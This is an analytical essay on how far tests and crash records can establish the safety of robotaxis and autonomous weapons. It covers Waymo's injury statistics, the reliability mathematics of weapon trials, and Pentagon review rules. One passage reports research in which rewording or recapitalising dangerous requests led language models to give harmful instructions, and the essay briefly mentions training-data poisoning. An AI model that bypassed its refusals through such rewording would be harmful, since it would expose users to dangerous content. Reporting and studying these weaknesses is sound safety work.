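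Cummings is most worried about developers letting generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, control weapons. On her chart of AI uses, this has the highest combination of unpredictability and possible harm, with self-driving cars just below. Her evidence comes largely from GPT-4, and her figure of 53 per cent accuracy in spatial reasoning comes from a 2023 study of image generators, so it is too old to show how often current models make mistakes. She also objects that nobody can predict when a mistake will occur, and this objection doesn't depend on those scores.

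In 2025 Cummings called for a moratorium on generative AI in weapon control until researchers could reliably predict hallucinations and developers had access to real-world test facilities. In 2026 she opposed a general ban on AI in weapons because the same technology also runs household devices and aircraft. These views are compatible because the moratorium covers only one kind of AI and would be temporary.

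The comparison with cars is strongest for computer vision, which weapons and cars use in much the same way. Cummings acknowledges that most AI in weapons today follows written rules, so her warnings apply better to weapons that militaries are now developing than to most already in service.

The comparison between self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons is weaker in other respects. An enemy will search for whatever makes a weapon fail, whereas pedestrians don't try to fool a car. ARI also mentions data poisoning, in which an adversary adds corrupted examples to the training data. Data on weapons are scarcer too, because it may be impossible to establish whom a strike hit, while a robotaxi company can study every crash.

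A weapon's purpose also changes which errors matter. A false detection makes a car brake but may make a weapon fire. After a missed detection, a car may hit someone, while a weapon usually holds fire. Engineers can make a car safer by having it brake on slight suspicion, but having a weapon fire on slight suspicion would be disastrous. These differences usually make weapons harder to test than cars, although telling a warship from empty sea is probably easier than driving through San Francisco.

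### Can a benchmark support a guarantee?

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues make a more general argument about deep learning, the use of large neural networks. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators want to establish that AI is safe before deployment, and they plan to rely on benchmark results.
2. A test can guarantee what happens in untested cases only if we understand what causes the result.
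3. Nobody has that understanding of deep-learning models, whose decisions depend on billions of learned correlations.
4. Therefore benchmark results can't guarantee how such models will behave in use.

If a car protects its passengers in a crash test at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to protect them at lower speeds, because they know how speed and the car's structure affect the outcome. A neural network may pass a benchmark through a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the test but not elsewhere, so a pass does not justify the same confidence about other conditions.

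Safety benchmark results can depend heavily on how the requests are worded. Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from one benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways without changing its meaning. They gave every version to 11 language models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. Rewording changed the safety score by at least 5 per cent for most models and by as much as 20 per cent for one. Sometimes a model that had refused a request gave harmful instructions when only the capitalisation changed. The experiment used fairly small chat models, so it gives no failure rate for cars, but the 4-degree rotation in the driving experiments had a similar effect.

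The second premise is right about guarantees but would be too strict as a rule about evidence. Pollsters can predict an election without understanding why each person votes as they do, because a random sample resembles the electorate. Similarly, if test drives were a random sample of a car's future drives, their failure rate would estimate its future failure rate. But because deaths are rare, estimating their rate would take an enormous sample. The problem is worse for weapons, because nobody can randomly sample the conditions of a future war.

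Benchmark scores give some evidence of how well a model drives. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores for eight driving models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation fell to 0.6 among the five models with the highest NAVSIM scores. NAVSIM's collision score predicted the closed-loop result less well (0.45) than its measure of progress along the route (0.83), partly because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Both tests also differ greatly from driving on real roads. A benchmark can help a developer reject a bad model, but it gives much weaker support for deploying one that scores well.

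Stanovsky and colleagues propose that high-risk systems, possibly including autonomous vehicles, should always have a human in the loop and audits of their behavior in use. Requiring a human in the loop could rule out driverless robotaxis however good their record. This seems too strict for cars, since a driving test can't guarantee how a person will drive either. But unlike a new driver's mistakes, a fault in a shared model affects a whole fleet.

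### What engineers can establish instead

If nobody can guarantee that a learned system is safe everywhere, engineers can try to support narrower claims, for example by restricting the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate. A robotaxi limited to mapped city streets in dry weather meets fewer kinds of situation, and test drives there resemble its future work more closely. Strange events can still happen inside the domain, as the Cruise accident showed, and the car must be able to detect when it has left the domain, for instance because the road ahead has flooded. Commanders could limit a weapon to the open sea or an area without civilians, but the enemy may not stay there.

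Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a model of a system has some property in every case the model allows. They suit decision rules better than learned perception. Engineers might prove that if the list of nearby objects is accurate and other cars brake no harder than a stated limit, the planner always leaves enough room to stop. They can't prove that the list is accurate, because that would require a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which they don't have. Likewise, a proof that a weapon always obeys its target list would not rule out an ambulance being on the list. Researchers can verify some properties of individual networks, such as whether tiny changes to an image alter the output, but Ullrich and colleagues don't expect formal safety proofs for complex driving systems at this stage.

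Another approach is to accept that the learned part will sometimes fail and put a simpler program in charge when it does. A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and switches to a backup, such as braking in lane, if the system breaks a rule. The backup can be simple enough for conventional testing. Some evidence suggests that simple rules help in emergencies. Gao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 28 kinds of dangerous event in which a rule-based planner succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the best of 20 learned models. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that monitors in the space-debris project detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

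A monitor can establish that the system will react to faults the monitor can detect. Some monitors flag inputs unlike the training data, but a lorry that resembles a missile launcher may be similar enough to that data to go unflagged. The backup action must also be safe in the circumstances. The Cruise car was pulling over when it dragged the woman, and robotaxis that stopped in place blocked streets in San Francisco and Wuhan. An attack drone can often hold fire safely, but if a ship's missile defence holds fire, the missile hits the ship.

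In scenario-based testing, engineers choose difficult situations and vary them systematically. In adversarial testing, they search for whatever makes the system fail. Both methods find faults much faster than waiting for them on the road, and one reproducible failure is enough to disprove a claim of safety. A long search that finds no failures gives some reassurance, depending on how hard and how widely the testers searched. But the failure rate in difficult scenarios is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, and testers can't search situations they haven't imagined. If the system is a weapon, an enemy will keep looking for failures after testing ends and has no reason to report them.

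## Judging self-driving cars by their crash record

A self-driving car's record on real roads might show how safe it is, even if tests can't. Robotaxis have now driven far enough for their crash records to be useful. Armed forces publish nothing comparable about autonomous weapons, so this kind of evidence is available only for vehicles. Crash records are a good measure of frequent harms, such as minor injuries, but a poor measure of deaths, which are rarer.

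### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its true death rate could still be well above zero, because a fleet that kills someone every 100 million miles on average will often get through 50 million without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would give such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the one for which

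e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = 3.0, or r = 3/n

Self-driving cars that have driven 100 million miles without a death could still have a true death rate as high as 3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the rate for American drivers.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to prove they were safe. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google's entire fleet was then 55 cars. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test driving before releasing them.

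A single death raises the number of miles required. The chance of having at most one death is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is 4.74, or about 435 million miles at the same benchmark of 1.09. A company whose first death came at 270 million miles would have to drive another 165 million without a second.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several estimates of this size for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula.

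By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers Kalra and Paddock's distance in about 16 months. The US death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014 and was about 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A company needs 224 million miles without a death if the rate is 1.34, which is less than Waymo has driven, and 272 million if the rate is 1.1, which is slightly more.

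But Waymo's record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car, and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI reviewed only seven months of crashes, so Waymo's full record may include more deaths.

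The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi. It includes rural highways, and it counts people killed, while a robotaxi's record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides a closer match. The institute is a research body funded by American car insurers. In the urban areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

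Applying the formula to each benchmark gives the distance a fleet must cover, in millions of miles, to show that it is no worse:

| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | US deaths, 2013 (1.09) | US deaths, 2022 (1.34) | Fatal-crash involvements on city streets (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 224 | 136 |
| 1 | 435 | 354 | 215 |
| 2 | 578 | 470 | 286 |

By the city benchmark, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, so Waymo's record looks encouraging. That distance would be enough to show that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers if it had one fatal crash, but not if it had two. A conclusion that one more crash could overturn is not secure, and Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths.

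Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that it avoids familiar human mistakes, such as speeding. But the simulations included only crashes that people had had, so they could not reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

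Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds in one respect. Waymo accumulated most of its miles by carrying paying passengers, so its evidence about rare harms came after deployment, and a new company would start with none.

### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are common enough to support firmer conclusions. Waymo publishes a regular comparison between its cars and human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash in which another party made contact with a Waymo, whoever was at fault, and estimates how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures to June 2026 imply the following:

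| Outcome of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Figures for individual cities can be more misleading. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

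Waymo took its methods from studies its researchers published in peer-reviewed journals. The most recent covers 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers overall and 90 per cent less frequent than for people driving the latest generation of cars. The lack of modern safety features in older human-driven cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

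The most independent study is by Teoh and colleagues, who have submitted it to a journal. They took crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had (interval 60 to 75 per cent). Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent (interval 68 to 89 per cent).

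That study provides strong evidence about injuries but almost none about deaths. It recorded no deaths, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had no fatal crashes about a third of the time.

### Objections to the comparison

A taxi company could look safe by keeping to easy roads. Waymo removes freeways from the crash figures for human drivers and weights the rest towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because crowded streets have more crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

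Teoh and colleagues didn't weight their figures this way, and they found a much smaller advantage for Waymo in San Francisco, with 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds. Their San Francisco area included Oakland and other surrounding places, so the human drivers probably had easier conditions than Waymo's cars. But neither study could fully match the driving conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the Teoh study were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Nobody had mileage by speed limit, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from driving on slower streets. The studies also provide little evidence about driving on freeways and none about driving in snow.

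Another objection concerns unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for this. Without that correction, its 82 per cent reduction would shrink to about 74 per cent.

A harsher check compares Waymo's own count of injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, with Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 1.49, which is not corrected for underreporting. This is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes many crashes that a driver might not have reported, but its rate is still 55 per cent lower. Underreporting could change the size of the advantage without removing it.

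Waymo also has an interest in the results. It publishes the report number of every crash it includes, so outsiders can check its selection, and Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result for injuries by a different method. But they depended on Waymo for the mileage and the written accounts of the crashes. Companies do not always report crashes fully. Cruise failed to do so after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and this led to a consent order with NHTSA in 2024.

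Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a sign that companies' written accounts of crashes are slanted. Jang had a language model read the accounts and identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi struck the other vehicle, but the model identified the robotaxi as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Some of the disagreement may be due to errors by the model. Even so, claims about who hit whom deserve less trust than counts of injuries.

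Software changes raise a harder problem, because Waymo pools the miles driven by every version it has used. The record is fairly recent, with more than a third of the miles driven in the first half of 2026, but an average can still hide a bad update. Suppose a new version drove 20 million miles, about five weeks' driving, and caused serious injuries as often as human drivers do. It would add about four serious crashes to the three on record, and Waymo could still report 88 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers would have.

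The change would show up sooner in minor injuries. Over those 20 million miles, Waymo's usual rate would produce about 13 injury crashes and the human rate about 75, a difference too large to be due to chance. The company could therefore detect a general decline in safety within weeks if it looked at each version separately. A fault that caused rare but severe harm could go unnoticed much longer.

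Finally, robotaxis often have nobody in them, which leaves fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that inflate them have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats also can't explain why fewer pedestrians are injured. Putting fewer people at risk is still a benefit, unless empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

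### Whether the results apply to other companies

Other American operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that was a lot. They warn that their results may not hold for other companies, or even for Waymo in new places.

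Jang compares the kinds of crashes that robotaxis and people have, which doesn't require mileage. When one human driver rear-ends another, one vehicle strikes and one is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles across all such crashes is 1. For all companies' robotaxis, the ratio in the more severe rear-end crashes was 0.12, or about 12 strikes for every 100 times a robotaxi was struck. Without Waymo it was 0.14, though there were so few crashes that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. This suggests that other companies' robotaxis also seldom run into the car ahead, but it can't show that they crash less often overall.

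The ratio would also make a robotaxi look safer than it is if it caused rear-end crashes by braking for no reason, as Cummings suspects some do. Rates per mile are a better test, and in the Teoh study other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars. The interval runs from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. There is no sign that needless braking makes drivers hit Waymos more often than they hit each other, though Waymos may well brake this way at times.

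Tesla withholds the written account of each crash from its reports, so its low number of reported injuries is hard to interpret. The Chinese government does not publish crash data, so outsiders can't judge Baidu's record either. Waymo's record is therefore evidence that a robotaxi service can have few injury crashes, but it doesn't show that a typical service does.

### The federal crash-reporting order

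Most of this evidence depends on the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. It requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Before the order, NHTSA learned of such crashes haphazardly, often from the news.

Many of the early reports described events that few people would call a crash. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports on automated driving up to the end of 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then removed those that were not crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control, which left 736 with usable accounts. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have reported, only 159 of these to the police. Counting all 1,692 reports as crashes would therefore overstate the number of police-reportable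 crashes about tenfold.

A robotaxi that needs towing isn't necessarily badly damaged, because companies send a tow truck for a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, but these figures don't show that the robotaxis were damaged more.

NHTSA's 2025 amendment to the order took effect on 16 June. It ended the requirement to report some kinds of minor crash that had seldom led to follow-up, and set a minimum level of property damage for reporting. Companies no longer have to file duplicate reports of the same crash, or monthly reports saying they had no crashes. NHTSA says most crashes that were reportable before still are. The change should make the data easier to compare with police records, but it also means that a fall in reports after June 2025 is not evidence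 of safer cars. Minor collisions that might have given early warning of a fault may now go unrecorded.

From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). We can't tell from these totals which kind of system is safer, because NHTSA's reporting order doesn't require companies to report how far the cars drove. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for every operator.

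The order is more useful for finding possible safety problems than for measuring risk. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on reports filed under the amended rules had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

### Harm that crash rates miss

*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a letter that NHTSA sent to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. NHTSA had recorded several cases of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning it did not regard these cases as rare oddities.

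These cases, like the blocked fire engine in San Francisco, don't appear in a crash rate unless the car hits something. Illegally passing a stopped school bus, the fault behind one Waymo recall, usually doesn't cause a crash either.

The letter is limited as evidence because it names no company and gives no rate for the cases Fischer describes. Human drivers also get in the way of ambulances, and nobody seems to have counted how often. To judge whether robotaxis are worse, cities would need to record how many minutes each kind of vehicle delays emergency crews and how much each kind drives. The letter also set no standard for developers to meet. It told them to bring proposed solutions to meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July, and warned that the agency could use its enforcement powers.

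Some crashes are also missing from the comparison. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not equipped for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes the crash because neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

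Waymo leaves out its vehicles that nobody touched because police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too. That makes the comparison consistent, but it would hide a real difference if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do. The effect on the injury figures is probably small. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Only two of them involved a Waymo that nobody hit.

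Crash counts also leave out what a car does after a crash. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph. It then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. The crash would have counted as one injury however long the car stayed there.

### What a human driver would have done in Santa Monica

Of the 78 crashes, Understanding AI found only one in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly have been partly to blame. This was the collision with a child in Santa Monica. The car had slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, while a human driver, according to Waymo's model, would have slowed only to about 14 mph.

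Waymo calls its modelled driver "NIEON", short for non-impaired with eyes on the conflict. This driver is never drunk or distracted, so it sets a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics. The standard is stricter only for reactions, though, because the model starts the human at the same speed as the robotaxi.

By a rough calculation, the robotaxi would probably not have hit the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph. It slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre, so if the robotaxi had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped in time from any speed below √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but according to Understanding AI, a school zone with a 15 mph limit began 40 feet away.

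If Waymo's model is right, the same arithmetic also shows how good the car's reactions were. The modelled human's squared speed fell by only 17² − 14² = 93. To hit the child at 6 mph or less, that driver would have had to approach at about 11 mph, or slightly faster, since a slower driver covers less ground before reacting. The robotaxi's quicker braking was therefore equivalent to a human driver approaching up to about 6 mph slower.

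Whether a typical driver would have done better depends on how fast people drive past that school at drop-off time. If most drive at 20 mph, the child was probably safer with the robotaxi, but if most slow to 10 mph, Waymo's comparison makes its car look better than it was. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, has opened an investigation. Measuring those speeds would do more to settle the question than refining the model of human reactions.

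## Testing autonomous weapons before they are used

Commanders have to decide whether to use an autonomous weapon largely on the evidence of tests, because no army can compare years of injuries with the human rate, as researchers have done for Waymo's cars. In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs those tests. Critics assume that no agreed standard exists, and anyone who doubts this will probably cite the directive first.

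### Why weapons have no crash record

An autonomous weapon may not be used in battle for years, whereas a robotaxi drives every day on the streets where regulators want it to be safe. Until the weapon is used, the only evidence of how it performs comes from trials. Live trials are scarce because they use up missiles and drones, need closed ranges and can't have people as targets.

Target-recognition software also encounters things on a battlefield that are absent or rare on a test range, such as families fleeing in overloaded lorries and burnt-out vehicles beside the road. Testers can add decoys, smoke and jamming, but they can only guess what an enemy will do after studying the weapon. A self-driving car's record in Phoenix remains decent evidence of its safety there as long as the city stays much the same. But when a weapon succeeds, its opponents have a reason to change the conditions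 in which it succeeded, so its record can go out of date.

Armed forces keep most test results secret. An honest record of combat use would also require finding out whom each strike hit, and the Pentagon has become less able to do this. A review by its inspector general, released in May 2026, found that the Pentagon had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for the data, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A senior steering committee had also stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told a congressional commission that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. Klasing is a campaigner, but the inspector general's findings are consistent with her statement.

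### How many faultless trials are enough

The reasoning behind the figures for deaths per mile also works for trials of a weapon. If a weapon behaves correctly with probability R in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is Rⁿ. Testers can reject a reliability of R or less once that chance drops below 5 per cent. For a reliability of 95 per cent, this takes 59 trials:

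0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

So 59 faultless trials support a claim of at least 95 per cent reliability, with 95 per cent confidence. Stronger claims need many more trials, and a single failure raises each number by more than half:

| Reliability claimed | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A weapon that is 99 per cent reliable fails an average of ten times in 1,000 attacks. If those failures are drones that fall harmlessly into a field, the army has wasted some money, but if they are attacks on buses, the failure rate is unacceptable. Testers need to count attacks on the wrong target separately from duds and set a much stricter limit for those attacks.

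The numbers of trials in the table are affordable for some weapons. If a drone costs $1,000, 299 trials use up at most about $300,000 worth of drones, which a large army could easily afford. For a missile that costs $1 million, the same number of trials could cost about $300 million. Testers can also fly a weapon's sensors past targets without firing anything. But a thousand video frames from one flight past one lorry count as little more than one trial, because the formula assumes independent trials.

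A bigger difficulty is that each number holds for only one set of conditions. Suppose an army wants to use a drone in five kinds of terrain, by day and by night, with and without jamming. That makes 20 combinations, and showing 99 per cent reliability in each would take 5,980 trials without a failure. If testers instead spread 299 trials over all 20, each combination would get about 15. A drone that failed 10 per cent of the time in a snowy forest at night under jamming would have about a one in five chance of passing all 15 trials there.

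Strictly speaking, the count also restarts after each software update, unless engineers can show that the update did not change the tested behaviour. That is hard to do, as Gao and colleagues found when they retrained a driving model and it got better at the task they had trained it on but worse at ordinary turns.

Testers already know a great deal about engines, fuses and warheads, so they need fewer live shots. This knowledge helps least with the learned part of the weapon, which is the part that worries the critics.

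### The Pentagon's process

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, normally requires a new autonomous weapon to pass two rounds of approval, each by three senior officials. Most of the testing takes place between the two rounds.

The first review takes place before formal development, which begins once engineers have reduced the main technical risks and have a preliminary design. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must also be designed to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or get an operator's input. Lawyers must have completed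 a preliminary review, and the programme must have a plan for testing.

Developmental testing then checks the weapon against its design requirements, first in parts and later as a whole. Engineers verify that the系统 meets its specification and validate that it does what its users need. AI components must prove "robust according to design requirements". If the requirements don't cover surrender, a weapon can meet them all and still attack soldiers who surrender. Because tests can miss faults, testers must also confirm that programmers can quickly retrain or rewrite the software to correct unintended behaviour after the weapon enters service.

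In operational testing, the intended users operate the weapon under realistic conditions while testers play an enemy who uses countermeasures. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for these tests. Congress created the director's office in 1983 to be independent of weapons' developers. The director approves test plans only for major programmes and others designated for oversight, but the directive requires testing for every weapon it covers, including cheap drones outside the director's oversight.

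The weapon has a second review before it is fielded, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. By then testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand it and switch it off. The programme also needs a final legal review and a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

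Approval covers particular uses. A weapon needs two new reviews if a substantial change in the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures takes it outside its earlier approval. As written, the directive therefore deals with distribution shift, since commanders could not send a weapon approved for deserts into a forest without new reviews.

### Exemptions, waivers and a pending update

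Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised weapons that defend ships or bases by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The Navy's Phalanx gun appears to fit the second description. The directive still requires testing for both kinds. But a drone with both a semi-autonomous mode and an autonomous one needs the reviews, even if its makers expect soldiers to use mainly the semi-autonomous one.

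The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice may have a classified annex, so legislators may learn much more than the public does. The Pentagon must also send Congress a yearly report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

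On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. On 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 text as the Pentagon's policy, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new one. If it has, it must tell Congress about the changes within 30 days.

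Yearly reviews could help, because the technology changes much faster than the directive has. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012 and the current one about ten years later. But a short deadline could lead to weaker rules. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

### Legal review under Article 36

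Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

A lawyer reviewing a rifle mostly needs to know about the rifle itself, for instance whether its bullets cause needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it. If a soldier later shoots a civilian, that is a matter of the soldier's conduct. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's choice of target, so the lawyer has to consider that choice in advance. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage,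 and they must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. To judge whether a weapon will allow its users to obey these rules, the lawyer needs testers to predict how it will behave.

A single test score can't show whether a weapon is lawful to use, because the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the recogniser. On a road with few military vehicles, a weapon that fired at every flagged vehicle would clearly be unlawful. A review might therefore approve such a weapon only under certain conditions, such as using it only at sea or only after a person has checked each target. Commanders would have to know when those conditions no longer held.

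Lawyers usually review a weapon only for its normal or expected use, since almost any object can be misused. This limit keeps the review of a rifle manageable, but it helps less with a learned system, which may fail even when used as its makers expected. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional commission that it can also be hard to work out afterwards why a complex AI system made a recommendation.

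Lawyers also have less time to review at least one kind of weapon. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must also issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to "low or manageable risk". The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version of the memo in November, so some details may have changed.

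A ten-day legal review may be enough for a gun that fires nets. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the length of the review matters less than the test results the lawyers receive. If the test report covers only clear weather and empty fields, another month of legal work would not show how the weapon behaves near a village.

States don't have to publish their reviews. Britain, which is bound by the Protocol, has military lawyers review new weapons but doesn't routinely release the results. Outsiders can find out that a review system exists, but they usually can't find out what evidence persuaded the reviewers.

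### What the Pentagon tells its testers

In 2025 the Pentagon published two guidebooks, mainly for the government teams that run developmental tests. The first, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It concludes that testers struggle to generalise from particular tests, which is similar to what Stanovsky and colleagues concluded about benchmarks. The guidebook's conclusion is more credible because the Pentagon wants to use these systems.

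The guidebook's main remedy is to involve testers early, while they can still influence the design. They should make sure that requirements are testable. "Reliably identifies enemy vehicles" is too vague to test, but a testable requirement might be that, in daylight and at up to a kilometre, the system flags at least 95 per cent of tanks of three named types and at most one in 1,000 civilian lorries. Testers should also examine the training data and use formal methods alongside physical tests. They should help decide how troops will use the system, because a recogniser that is too inaccurate for firing a weapon may still be useful for directing a camera.

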